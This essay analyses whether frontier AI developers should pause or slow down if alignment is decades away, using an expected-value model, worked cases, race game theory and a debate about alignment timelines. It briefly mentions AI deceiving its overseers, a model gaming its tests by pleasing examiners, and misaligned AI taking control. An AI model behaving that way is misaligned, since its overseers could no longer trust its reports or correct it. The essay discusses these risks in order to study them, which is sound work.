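# Is a pause or slowdown in frontier AI research justified if alignment is decades away?

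## What exactly is the question?

Since at least 2023, some researchers and campaigners have called for companies to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. They fear that companies will build AI powerful enough to transform or end civilisation before anyone knows how to make it safe. If building such AI takes a few years and making it safe takes decades, a company that joins the competition may do harm even if all its staff mean well. Whether it does depends partly on facts and partly on the meaning of a few terms that people in the debate use loosely.

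*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and society intend, including when it is more capable than they are. The last condition is the hard one because engineers can check and correct the work of a weak system, but they cannot count on catching the mistakes or deceptions of one that is smarter than they are. A chatbot that follows instructions today may therefore be far from aligned in this sense. *Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI capable enough to change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, or to take control from humans.

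In the argument for a pause, a *catastrophe* is human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on advanced AI, defines "catastrophic risk" much more broadly. According to the National Law Review, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, meets the law's definition. Humanity would recover from such an incident and could change course afterwards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary risk framework from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is closer to the meaning used in the argument for a pause.

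A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains AI at or near the highest level of capability. California sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations to train one model. This threshold is easier to enforce, but it stays fixed while the frontier advances.

### Risk compared with what?

The argument for a pause is about expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It is also counterfactual, meaning it compares a pause with what would happen otherwise, not with a world in which nothing goes wrong.

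Suppose Anna is at a late-night party in the countryside, sober but very tired, and is thinking of driving three friends home. Her chance of a serious crash is 1 in 1,000. If her friends would otherwise go with a drunk driver whose chance of a crash is 1 in 100, her offer cuts their risk by 90%. If they would otherwise sleep on the sofa, her offer adds a risk. Anna may not know which they would do. Let *p* be the probability that they would go with the drunk driver. Their risk is *p* × 1/100 without her offer and 1/1,000 with it, so the offer makes them safer only if *p* is above 1 in 10. Whether Anna should expect her offer to make them safer therefore depends on what they would probably do without it, as well as on how safely she drives.

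A safety-minded AI company is in Anna's position. It may displace a more reckless rival, or it may help start a journey that could have waited. Unlike Anna, it can also make the other drivers leave sooner and go faster by setting out itself. The stakes are also much higher. With about eight billion people alive, one extra percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the people who would have been born later. By this calculation, a small change in the probability of catastrophe can outweigh a large and certain commercial or scientific benefit.

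### Two clocks

*Time to TAI* is the number of years until someone would build TAI if nobody paused. *Time to alignment* is the number of years of work until someone could build it safely. Trouble arises when the time to TAI is shorter, because developers can then build TAI before they know how to do so safely.

The size of the gap matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose TAI is 5 years away and alignment is 30. A pause would then have to last 25 years, and a one-year delay would still leave a gap of 24 years. If alignment is instead 6 years away, a one-year delay would close the gap, provided alignment research continues in the meantime.

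Nobody can confidently predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive or when alignment will be solved, so the practical question is how likely TAI is to come first, and by how much. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) saw a serious chance of TAI within a few years and thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare. He was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was married to the president of Anthropic.

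"Decades away" can mean two things, and the case for a pause depends on which is meant. It can mean calendar years at today's level of effort. If 1,000 researchers would need 30 years, then 3,000 might need little more than 10, and a government that wanted safe AI could spend money instead of stopping anyone. Or it can mean *serial time*, which is research time that extra people or computers cannot shorten because each step needs the one before. A medical trial that follows its patients for ten years takes ten years, however many doctors run it. If alignment needs decades of serial time, hiring will not help much, and the only remedy is for TAI to arrive later. Karnofsky leaned towards the second meaning, since the doubt about whether decades would be enough applied "even given a lot of effort".

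### Four choices that people run together

People who ask whether AI companies should stop may have any of four choices in mind. A would-be developer can decide not to enter the race. A developer that is already racing can drop out. All frontier developers can pause together, halting any rise in frontier capabilities for some period. Or they can all slow down, so that capabilities still rise, but later or more slowly than they otherwise would. One company can stay out or drop out on its own, but a pause or slowdown by everyone needs agreement among rivals, and probably governments to enforce it.

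Never entering frontier AI research has different effects from leaving it later. A company that never enters doesn't draw investment into the field or put competitive pressure on other companies. If it enters and leaves after several years, it can't undo those effects. Its published methods remain available and its engineers can join a competitor, while its safety research and influence on policy may well disappear. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a company should never have started and that it should now stay.

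A joint pause can also be justified when a unilateral one isn't. If everyone shared Karnofsky's views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on raising general AI capabilities, on building the hardware for very large training runs, and on the algorithmic advances that feed into them. Developers would resume once they knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, then stop again before the next dangerous step. This cycle might plausibly last for decades. But he was unsure whether a partial pause would do any good. He feared, among other things, that a badly designed rule would work as an honour system, so that the people most worried about the risks would leave AI development while the least worried raced ahead.

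Anthropic has moved from one side of this distinction to the other. In the first version of its scaling policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead. Anthropic has an obvious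 commercial interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not show that it is wrong.

Someone can also oppose a worldwide pause and still think a particular company shouldn't build frontier AI. A company with poor security and no safety research to contribute should stay out of the race whether or not a worldwide pause would be wise. Someone who thinks a worldwide pause would require intolerable policing can still refuse to found an AI company.

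A pause also differs from a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for "pacing", in which training continues but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says in the same passage that the industry must slow down. Someone who believes that alignment needs thirty years of sequential work should find this unsatisfying, because a slowdown of a year or two would provide little of that time.

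A single company can also delay its work without leaving frontier AI development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. This delay is a slowdown by one developer, and it should not count as evidence for or against leaving frontier development altogether.

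### The claim, premise by premise

The strongest charge against joining the race concerns an *entrant*, meaning the developer whose decision to join, or to stay, is in question. It has four premises:

1. TAI will come before researchers solve alignment.
2. TAI built at that point is likely to cause a catastrophe.
3. The entrant brings TAI closer, or makes a pause harder to achieve.
4. The entrant's good effects do not outweigh this.

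If all four are true, the entrant does net harm, whatever its intentions, and should stay out.

Much depends on the word "likely". Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers build sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the 2023 trajectory. That range includes both near-certain ruin and odds that some people would accept in exchange for cures to most diseases. Yudkowsky is at the pessimistic end, writing in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that those who rush for the benefits before solving alignment "get nothing, and worse than nothing". He is one of the best-known advocates of stopping, but he would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

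An entrant's *acceleration effect* is how much sooner TAI arrives because of it. This effect comes from the entrant's own research, the investment it attracts and the rivals it spurs on. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that for a company in Anthropic's position "being ahead also accelerates the field". *Against Racing to AGI*, a paper on the competition to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities or better), argues that racing also undermines the prospects of technical safety research. If so, an entrant could both bring TAI forward and delay alignment.

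The main dispute with Anthropic is over the fourth premise. Amodei says the company was founded on the idea that, by building carefully, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Critics make the same comparison and conclude that the company makes the risk higher.

None of this settles what all developers should do together. The case for a joint pause relies on the same premises about timing and danger but not on the two about the entrant, so a reader can think that no existing company does net harm and still favour a pause by all of them. The case also requires that the pause would hold, that people would use the time to make progress on alignment, and that the gain would outweigh what is lost by waiting.

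The main objections are these:

- Alignment may take years and not decades, or TAI may be further off than it looks.
- A careful developer may lower the risk through its research and by leading rivals to adopt safer practices, a process that Amodei calls a "race to the top".
- A developer that would stop before building TAI may never build the dangerous system at all.
- Waiting has a price, because people alive today will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.
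- Developers may waste the extra time, or a pause may end in a sudden leap in capabilities.
- A developer or country that holds back alone may hand the lead to someone more reckless or more authoritarian.
- The moral arithmetic may be faulty: *The standard case for delaying AI* contends that the usual utilitarian argument for delay depends on assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian.

People inside the AI industry now raise this question too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Amodei argued for it by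 citing the value of "an extra year or two", a much shorter period than the decades considered here. Any of the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, but their proposals depend on the others doing the same.

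## When does one more developer in the race do net harm?

A new developer may lower the risk of catastrophe in some ways and raise it in others, so judging whether it does net harm requires adding those effects together. The sum below is a rough illustration with invented inputs, not an established model, but it shows which disagreements change the answer.

### Adding up the effects of entry

The case for entering the race starts with the entrant being more careful than its rivals. Suppose a rival will build transformative AI (TAI) if the entrant stays out, with a risk of catastrophe of *rR*. If the entrant joins and builds TAI first, the risk is *rE*, which is lower than *rR* if the entrant is more careful. That care directly reduces the risk only if the entrant builds TAI first. If the chance of that is *p*, the reduction is *p* × (*rR* − *rE*).

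People at a safety-minded company can overestimate how much it reduces risk if they forget to multiply by *p*, the company's chance of building TAI first. If the risk would be 15% if the company built TAI and 30% if a competitor did, a company with a one-in-four chance of being first cuts the risk by less than 4 percentage points, rather than halving it. The benefit is smaller still if competitors finish their own systems soon afterwards, since one safe system does not by itself stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

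Another developer entering the race also brings TAI forward. If TAI arrives *a* years sooner, and each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk by *s*, then the new developer adds *a* × *s* to the risk, regardless of who wins.

Even when a rival wins, the entrant may have changed how that rival behaved. Let *c* be the risk that rivals add by cutting corners to keep up, and *b* the risk that they remove by copying the entrant's safety work. The net effect on risk is (1 − *p*)(*c* − *b*). Two papers give some reason to include *c*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each added company can make the others run harder. The term *b* should include only safety work that would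 not have happened otherwise, which excludes results that the entrant's researchers would have published from a university anyway.

Finally, entry may make a long joint pause less likely, for instance by adding a company whose investors would lose money from a pause. Let *k* be the fall in the probability of such a pause, and *rP* the risk that would remain after it. Entry then adds *k* × (*rR* − *rP*) to the risk.

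Put together, the sum is:

Change in risk = −*p*(*rR* − *rE*) + *as* + (1 − *p*)(*c* − *b*) + *k*(*rR* − *rP*)

A negative result means that entry makes a catastrophe less likely. Adding the effects is a first approximation that works best when each is small. For example, if there were already a 10% chance of a long pause without the entrant, the first three terms would matter only in the other 90% or so of cases, so each should shrink by about a tenth.

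### Three cases

Whether one more developer does net harm depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI (TAI) will come. In case A, alignment is tractable, so a careful developer can do much better than a careless one. In case B, alignment is decades away but TAI is near. In case C, both are decades away.

| Input | A: alignment tractable | B: alignment decades away, TAI near | C: both decades away |
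|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the entrant is first (*p*) | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Risk if a rival builds TAI (*rR*) | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Risk if the entrant builds TAI (*rE*) | 15% | 88% | 45% |
| Acceleration (*a*) | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Fall in risk per extra year (*s*) | 3 points | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| Risk from rivals cutting corners (*c*) | 1 point | 1 point | same as *b* |
| Risk removed by rivals copying (*b*) | 2 points | 0 | same as *c* |
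| Lost chance of a long pause (*k*) | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Risk after a long pause (*rP*) | 10% | 20% | 20% |

These inputs give the following changes in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points:

| Effect of entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater care | −3.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Acceleration | +1.5 | +0.25 | +3.0 |
| Behaviour of rivals | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Lost chance of a long pause | +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
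| **Total** | **−2.6** | **+1.9** | **about +3.4** |

Entry helps in case A and does net harm in the other two. The result in case A is fairly robust. For the harms to outweigh the benefits, the entrant would have to bring TAI forward by about 16 months instead of six, or lower the chance of a long pause by 15 percentage points instead of two.

In Case B, entry would lower the risk by a quarter of a point if it had no effect on the chance of a pause and did not lead rivals to cut corners. So a critic has to show that the entrant makes rivals more reckless or a pause less likely, as well as that alignment is decades away and TAI is near. Even if entry did not lead rivals to cut corners, lowering the chance of a long pause by 0.4 points would be enough to make it harmful.

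Someone who is unsure whether the world is more like case A or case B should expect entry to lower the risk only if they think case A is more than about 42% likely. A founder therefore can't justify joining the race merely by saying that alignment *might* be tractable.

The calculation is different for a developer already in the race, which should count only what leaving would still change. If leaving would undo only half of the acceleration in case B, half of the corner-cutting and half of the damage to the chance of a pause, staying would add 0.7 points to the risk, compared with 1.9 for entering.

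### Why greater care may hardly count

If the entrant wins, it halves the risk in case A but lowers it only from 90% to 88% in case B. It may be equally careful in both cases, running the same tests and being just as willing to spend money on safety. But its care can lower the risk much only if somebody knows how to align TAI, just as hiring the more careful of two bomb-disposal experts helps only if somebody knows how to defuse that type of bomb.

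Grace (2022) also argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that it is futile for safety-minded designers to win an arms race if they have no way to make AI safe enough for everyone to survive.

Entry lowers the risk only if the entrant's chance of building TAI first is above about 6% in case A, about 88% in case B, and about 72% in case C. A new company could perhaps have a 6% chance, but it is very unlikely to have one as high as 88%.

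People who think alignment is very hard should therefore care less about which company wins. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez accepted this in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), a post for alignment researchers. They assumed that AI with broad human-level abilities was 5 to 15 years away and that current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. On those assumptions, most of the risk came from having no solution at all. To raise the chance of finding one, they were willing to accept a lower chance that the winner would share their values or would use a solution if it had one. They acknowledged this trade-off, and Larsen thought it was the best argument against their proposal.

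An important exception is that a careful developer may notice its system is unsafe and refuse to finish it, while a careless one carries on. The careful developer then never builds dangerous TAI, so *p* is zero, the care term disappears, and the argument depends on the other terms.

### What a year is worth

Critics often complain that AI companies speed up AI development. How much harm this does depends on *s*, which depends on how far apart the two clocks are.

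Suppose alignment will take between 20 and 40 years, with every year in that range equally likely, so that researchers have a 5% chance of solving it in each one. Suppose also that TAI carries an 80% risk of catastrophe before they solve it and a 20% risk afterwards, a difference of 60 points. If TAI is due in 30 years, one more year of preparation lowers the risk by 5% of 60 points, so *s* is 3 points, as in case C. If TAI is due in 5 years, researchers have no chance of solving alignment in the extra year, so *s* would be zero. Case B uses half a point instead because partial progress might help a little.

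Acceleration does the most harm when TAI and alignment are likely to arrive at about the same time. In case C it accounts for 3 of the 3.4 points of harm, even though TAI is decades away and the entrant has only a 5% chance of building it. When alignment is far behind, as in case B, bringing TAI forward by six months adds only a quarter of a point, because the world would be unprepared either way. This weakens the argument of those who think alignment is decades away but criticize a company mainly for shortening timelines by a few months.

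Their better complaint is that another developer makes a pause less likely. In case B, a long joint pause would cut the risk from 90% to 20%, so each percentage point lost from the probability of a pause adds 0.7 points of risk. If one more developer lowers that probability by two points (*k* = 2), the risk rises by 1.4 points. This is the largest harm in case B, but it is also the hardest to estimate, and the value of *k* is only a guess.

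An entrant could even have a negative *k* if it used its fame and its access to decision-makers to make a long pause more likely. Raising the chance of such a pause by about 0.7 percentage points would offset all its other net harm in case B.

Whether rivals would agree to such a pause depends partly on the same facts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology advances beyond what is known to be safe. Greater danger and faster progress on safety each make the firms more likely to hold back. In case B, the great danger makes holding back more likely, but the slow progress on safety makes it less likely.

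A year of delay may also reduce risk more if it comes late. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, though that figure is not an estimate of the real risk. Each extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which at that level of risk cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. That is two-thirds of the reduction from a whole year in cases A and C.

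Larsen and colleagues give several reasons why time late in AI development is worth more than time early on. There will probably be more alignment researchers by then, they will know more about the kind of system they have to make safe, and they may have capable AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a year of research with such assistants could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. If they are right, another developer that speeds up the early stages of AI but lengthens the final stretch could do net good, even if TAI arrives somewhat sooner.

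Delay can also make things worse. In Gan's model, if all the danger came at a constant rate from having powerful systems in use, and none from the jump to stronger ones, going slower would only lengthen the exposure. Then *s* would be negative, and acceleration would count in the entrant's favour.

### Must a company race if its rivals do?

A company looking after its own interests would weigh the decision differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike. The catastrophe, however large, therefore doesn't affect a company's choice between moving first and letting a rival do so. As a result, the companies may race even though they would all be better off waiting.

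Grace is less sure that racing is in anyone's interest. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 unit and anyone who builds alone takes 10 units from the other side. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds. The average payoffs to one player are now:

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
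|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. In between, each player does best by doing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to switch once both are waiting or both are building. The choice then depends on what each expects the other to do, so communication could be very valuable. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, but the game shows that danger alone does not force everyone to race to build AI.

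The fact that other companies are racing does not show that it is wise to join them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI companies to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether there is treasure or an army inside. An essay in *Time* adds that advanced AI itself may win the race, which can make rushing the losing move. According to the essay, the answer depends partly on how much safety people gain by going slower, which is the same quantity as *s*.

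### When to trade safety for speed

A developer that has joined the race must still decide how to divide its effort between safety and speed. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a condition for this choice in a two-player race. Let *w* be your chance of winning, *g* the chance that your AI is safe if you win, and *h* the chance that your rival's is safe if it wins. An unsafe AI is worth 0, your own safe AI is worth 1, and your rival's safe AI is worth *v*, which is between 0 and 1. The expected value is then *wg* + (1 − *w*)*vh*.

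Now move a little effort from safety to speed, so that *w* rises by Δ*w* and *g* falls by Δ*g*. You gain Δ*w* × (*g* − *vh*), because you will sometimes win where your rival would have. You lose *w* × Δ*g*, because your AI is less likely to be safe when you do win. The move is worthwhile only if the gain is larger, which gives:

(Δ*g*/*g*) ÷ (Δ*w*/*w*) < 1 − *vh*/*g*

The left side is the percentage of your safety you give up for each 1% rise in your chance of winning. The right side is the share of the expected value you would lose if your rival won instead.

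Suppose you have a 40% chance of winning, and you don't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. Your AI would have a 50% chance of being safe, and your rival's would have a 40% chance. The right side is then 0.2. If working faster would raise your chance of winning from 40% to 44%, you should accept a fall in your own safety from 50% to about 49%, but no more. If your rival is as careful as you, you should accept no fall at all, and if it is more careful, you should move effort from speed to safety.

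The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win. As you cut corners to match the rival, your chance of winning rises toward one half and your safety falls in proportion toward the rival's level. The author accepted a reader's correction to the original algebra. If you don't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, you should begin to cut corners only if your chance of winning is below one in four. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is. A more reckless rival makes it more important that you win, but matching it also sacrifices more safety, and the two effects cancel.

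These results are milder than the usual picture of a race to the bottom, which assumes that whoever spends the most on capabilities is certain to win. Under that assumption, a tiny extra effort can decide who wins. If extra effort only improves the odds, a developer has much less reason to sacrifice safety.

But the condition can't be used to decide whether anyone should enter. In case A, the entrant's AI would avoid catastrophe with a probability of 85% and the rival's with a probability of 70%, so if the entrant doesn't mind who wins, the right side of the condition is about 0.18. In case B, the probabilities are 12% and 10%, and the right side is about 0.17. The condition therefore permits almost the same amount of corner-cutting in both cases, although entry lowers the risk in one and raises it in the other. It also assumes that the race is already happening and that entry doesn't affect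 when TAI arrives or whether everyone might pause.

Unlike the two-player condition, Grace's spreadsheet model of a race also lets one side's safety work protect the other. In her example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities, and half the value of a player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player does best to put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero, because it brings the rival halfway to full safety. This supports doing safety research, but it is a poor argument for founding a frontier company, since the player does all its good without building TAI. An entrant would have to show that it needs frontier models to produce research of that quality.

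### When delay beats research

Larsen and colleagues wanted more researchers to work on delaying dangerous AI instead of on alignment, for example by persuading companies of the danger or developing tests that would reveal it. One of their main reasons was that a delay gives every researcher in the field extra time. A reader turned this into a rule. A researcher who has *n* years left to work, and could instead delay transformative AI by *m* years for a field of *N* researchers, should choose the delay when *m* × *N* is greater than *n*. With 300 researchers and ten years to go, a 13-day delay would be worth more than ten years of one average researcher's work.

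It may be very hard for one person to cause such a delay. In a comment on the same post, a forum user called Linch guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance capabilities. Cancelling ten years of work by one average member of the larger group would delay TAI by about three hours. That would give the 300 alignment researchers a tenth of a year of extra research in total, whereas you could have done ten years of it yourself. Buying time would therefore make sense only if you were a hundred times better at it than at alignment research. Someone who can change a whole company's policy might be, but most people would not.

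By the same rule, a new entrant can also do net harm. Suppose a company employs 200 alignment researchers for five years, none of whom would otherwise have worked on the problem. This adds 1,000 researcher-years. If the company also brings TAI forward by six months, and 3,000 people work on alignment worldwide, the field loses 1,500 researcher-years. The company has then set alignment back by 500 researcher-years, even if its safety team looks good to insiders.

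This comparison treats every year of research as equally useful. If alignment mostly needs serial time, the 200 extra researchers are worth less than calculated. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a company that gave a few of them better tools could offset a good deal of acceleration. The rule also compares only two ways of getting more research done, and if alignment is thirty years behind, an extra 1,500 years of work spread over six months may make almost no difference to the risk.

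### What the formula leaves out

The inputs to the formula are not independent. An entrant with a good chance of building TAI first probably also speeds up the field and alarms its rivals, so a high *p* tends to come with a high *a* and a high *c*. Multiplying separate averages can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose an entrant has an even chance of bringing TAI forward by a year when each year is worth 3 points, and otherwise *a* and *s* are both zero. The expected loss is 1.5 points, but multiplying the average acceleration by the average value of a year gives only 0.75.

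The formula also counts nothing except catastrophe. It omits the benefits of TAI, including the possibility raised in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could save people who would otherwise die within decades. It also omits the risks that terrorists might use the entrant's models to make weapons and that politicians or executives might use obedient AI to seize power. An AI that does exactly what a dictator wants would not count as a catastrophe here, as long as humans could still regain control.

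The research group Forethought tries to include some of this in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which measures the benefit of preventing an AI takeover as the fall in its probability multiplied by the value of the future that follows. It estimates that this future is worth roughly 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control. The future is worth less if automation comes in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian states may have more influence by then. This would increase the harm from acceleration in case B and reduce it in case C. But Forethought warns that the people who made the estimate might have ranked these dates differently on another day, so it is better evidence that timing matters than that any particular date is best.

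Some people would reject the whole method. In case A the entrant lowers the overall risk by 2.6 points, but it also has a 25% chance of building TAI that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. So it accepts a nearly 4% chance of causing the catastrophe itself, and endangers billions of people who never agreed to this. We don't normally let someone endanger a stranger's life just because another person would have endangered it more. A defender of the entrant can reply that the strangers are safer as a result and would presumably choose the smaller risk if asked. This reply has some force in case A, where the overall risk falls, but none in cases B and C.

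## How long might alignment take, and how long is there?

The hypothetical cases A and B led to opposite answers mainly because alignment was tractable in one and decades away in the other. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and no experiment directly measures how long alignment will take. People base their estimates on the kind of work they think remains. Some think it is mostly engineering, which goes faster with more staff and computers. Others think researchers still lack the right concepts, and that finding them could take as long as it has in other sciences.

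### Why some research may need decades

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, used a hypothetical example to explain the need for serial time. Suppose that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 consist of four chunks of 25 years, which adding more people can't speed up. If such an AI is due in 26 years, there is just enough time. Now suppose a company completes all 900 years of the parallel work but brings the AI forward by two years. Measured only in researcher-years, the company has helped, but it has made success impossible because the 25-year chunks can no longer be finished in time.

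Soares thinks the alignment work that many people can share is mostly observation, such as studying how existing models behave, and that theory is the slow part. As he reads the history of mathematics and physics, a field often forms around concepts that are slightly wrong, then a new generation learns them, sees where they fail and finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join. He has also noticed that a talented newcomer to alignment tends to open a new line of research instead of speeding up an old one, so four times as many researchers would not finish in a quarter of the time.

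This is an argument from analogy, and alignment might be a different sort of problem. Engineers built sound bridges long before they had a good theory of materials, but they learned partly from bridges that collapsed. Nobody could learn that way from an AI that had permanently taken control.

In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, Arnold (2025) applies Soares's argument to Anthropic. Today's developers release a model, see what goes wrong, try an obvious fix and do better with the next one. Arnold accepts that this can work while each model is only slightly stronger than the last. He expects it to fail once AI rapidly improves itself, because the final system would differ greatly from the one people tested.

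One reason is that a much more capable AI may come to understand the world in different terms from the ones people used to specify its goals. Suppose its developers train it to protect people, and it later learns how to copy a human mind into a computer. It would then have to decide whether the copy is a person and whether it is acceptable to destroy the original. Training on ordinary cases might never have settled these questions, and a weak system would never have faced them. A second reason is that small errors matter more as a system gets better at pursuing its goals. A clumsy student who wants high marks will study, but a brilliant and unscrupulous one might break into the examiner's computer. Arnold therefore thinks that researchers need to define abstract concepts extremely precisely, including some that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years.

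He suggests that this might take 10 to 30 years. He bases the range on how long deep conceptual work has seemed to take in the past, not on adding up the lengths of specific tasks. He also admits that he doesn't know which experiments would lead to the understanding he wants. A commenter on his draft rejected another of his premises, that any AI able to make scientific breakthroughs must pursue goals in a dangerous way. The commenter saw no serious barrier to an AI that does research as a tree of small, local tasks, with an order to stop if any of them looks unsafe. If the commenter is right, people could get a lot of useful work from advanced AI without first settling what it should ultimately value.

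### Fifteen per cent or five

Arnold thinks there is at least a 60% chance that aligning superhuman AI is very hard. He considers 15% a reasonable low estimate of the chance that alignment would require a pause of 10 to 30 years, and he thinks even 15% would make Anthropic's strategy of racing unreasonable. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that a 15% chance would be decisive but estimated the chance at about 5%, and later at 2 to 5%. Arnold concedes that if he believed 5%, he would not know how to weigh the danger against the risk of catastrophic misuse.

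A rough calculation shows why a difference of ten percentage points matters so much. If, as assumed earlier, TAI carries an 80% risk of catastrophe when it comes before alignment and a 20% risk when it comes after, then a long pause cuts the risk by 60 percentage points in a world where alignment needs one. If the probability of being in that world is 15%, as Arnold has it, the expected reduction is 9 points. At 5% it is 3 points, and at 2% it is 1.2.

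Suppose a long pause would also raise the chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship that rules through AI, by 5 percentage points. The pause would then be worthwhile at 15% but not at 5%, and the two risks would balance at a little over 8%. Even Arnold's figure would not justify a pause that raised the risk of dictatorship enough, while Hatfield-Dodds's would easily justify one that didn't raise it at all. So knowing someone's view of alignment isn't enough to tell whether they would favor a pause.

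Neither man derives his number from data. Arnold suspects that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low, which is plausible because their jobs depend on the company's strategy. But Arnold may be biased too, since he has argued for years that Anthropic should slow down. Both numbers also come from a conversation, and Hatfield-Dodds was not giving the company's official view.

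He qualified the lower figure, saying he would go "maybe-much higher" on the claim that alignment will take at least some years of serial research using models stronger than today's best. That makes a pause of a few years much more likely to be necessary than one of ten. It also affects when to pause, because researchers can't study models that don't exist yet.

### Aligning AI one step at a time

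Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave Arnold a different reason to doubt that alignment needs decades. He accepts that today's methods would fail on an AI of unlimited power, but says nobody has to align such a system straight away. Using IQ as a loose stand-in for capability, he asks whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way that people can check, and whether that one could do the same for an IQ of 160. The process would only need to continue until AI was strong enough to help end the immediate danger, for instance by inventing a technology that stops anyone from building reckless AI. Researchers could then take as long as they liked over the harder problem.

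Whether this works depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose there are 20 steps, and each has a 99% chance of producing a successor as well aligned as its predecessor. The chance that all of them succeed is about 82%, but it falls to 36% if each step is only 95% reliable. These figures assume that nobody catches a failure. If people can tell that a step has gone wrong, they can retry it, and a modest success rate would be enough. Thomas's condition that people can check the help is therefore essential. A model that passes its tests because it has learned to please its examiners would make the scheme fail, since every later step would build on it.

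Arnold finds the argument reasonable and relies on something like it himself, but he is still worried. He doubts that an AI could quickly invent such a powerful technology without already raising the hard philosophical problems, and he thinks such an AI would be close to dangerous even if it were safe when first built. The only suitable technology that seems plausible to him is one that makes humans much more intelligent, by improving their biology or copying their minds into computers. People would still have to stop everyone else from building reckless AI for as long as the danger lasted, despite determined and clever opposition.

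Arnold does not know of a thorough reply from people who think alignment is very hard. Thomas's argument does not show that alignment is easy. To answer it, though, a pessimist has to show that methods would fail before AI becomes strong enough to give us more time, not just at the far end of the scale.

### Would an extra year or two be enough?

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful than Arnold about what a short delay could achieve. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them could teach researchers little about dangerous AI. He argues that today's models give researchers abundant evidence about how to build AI well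 and how it can go wrong.

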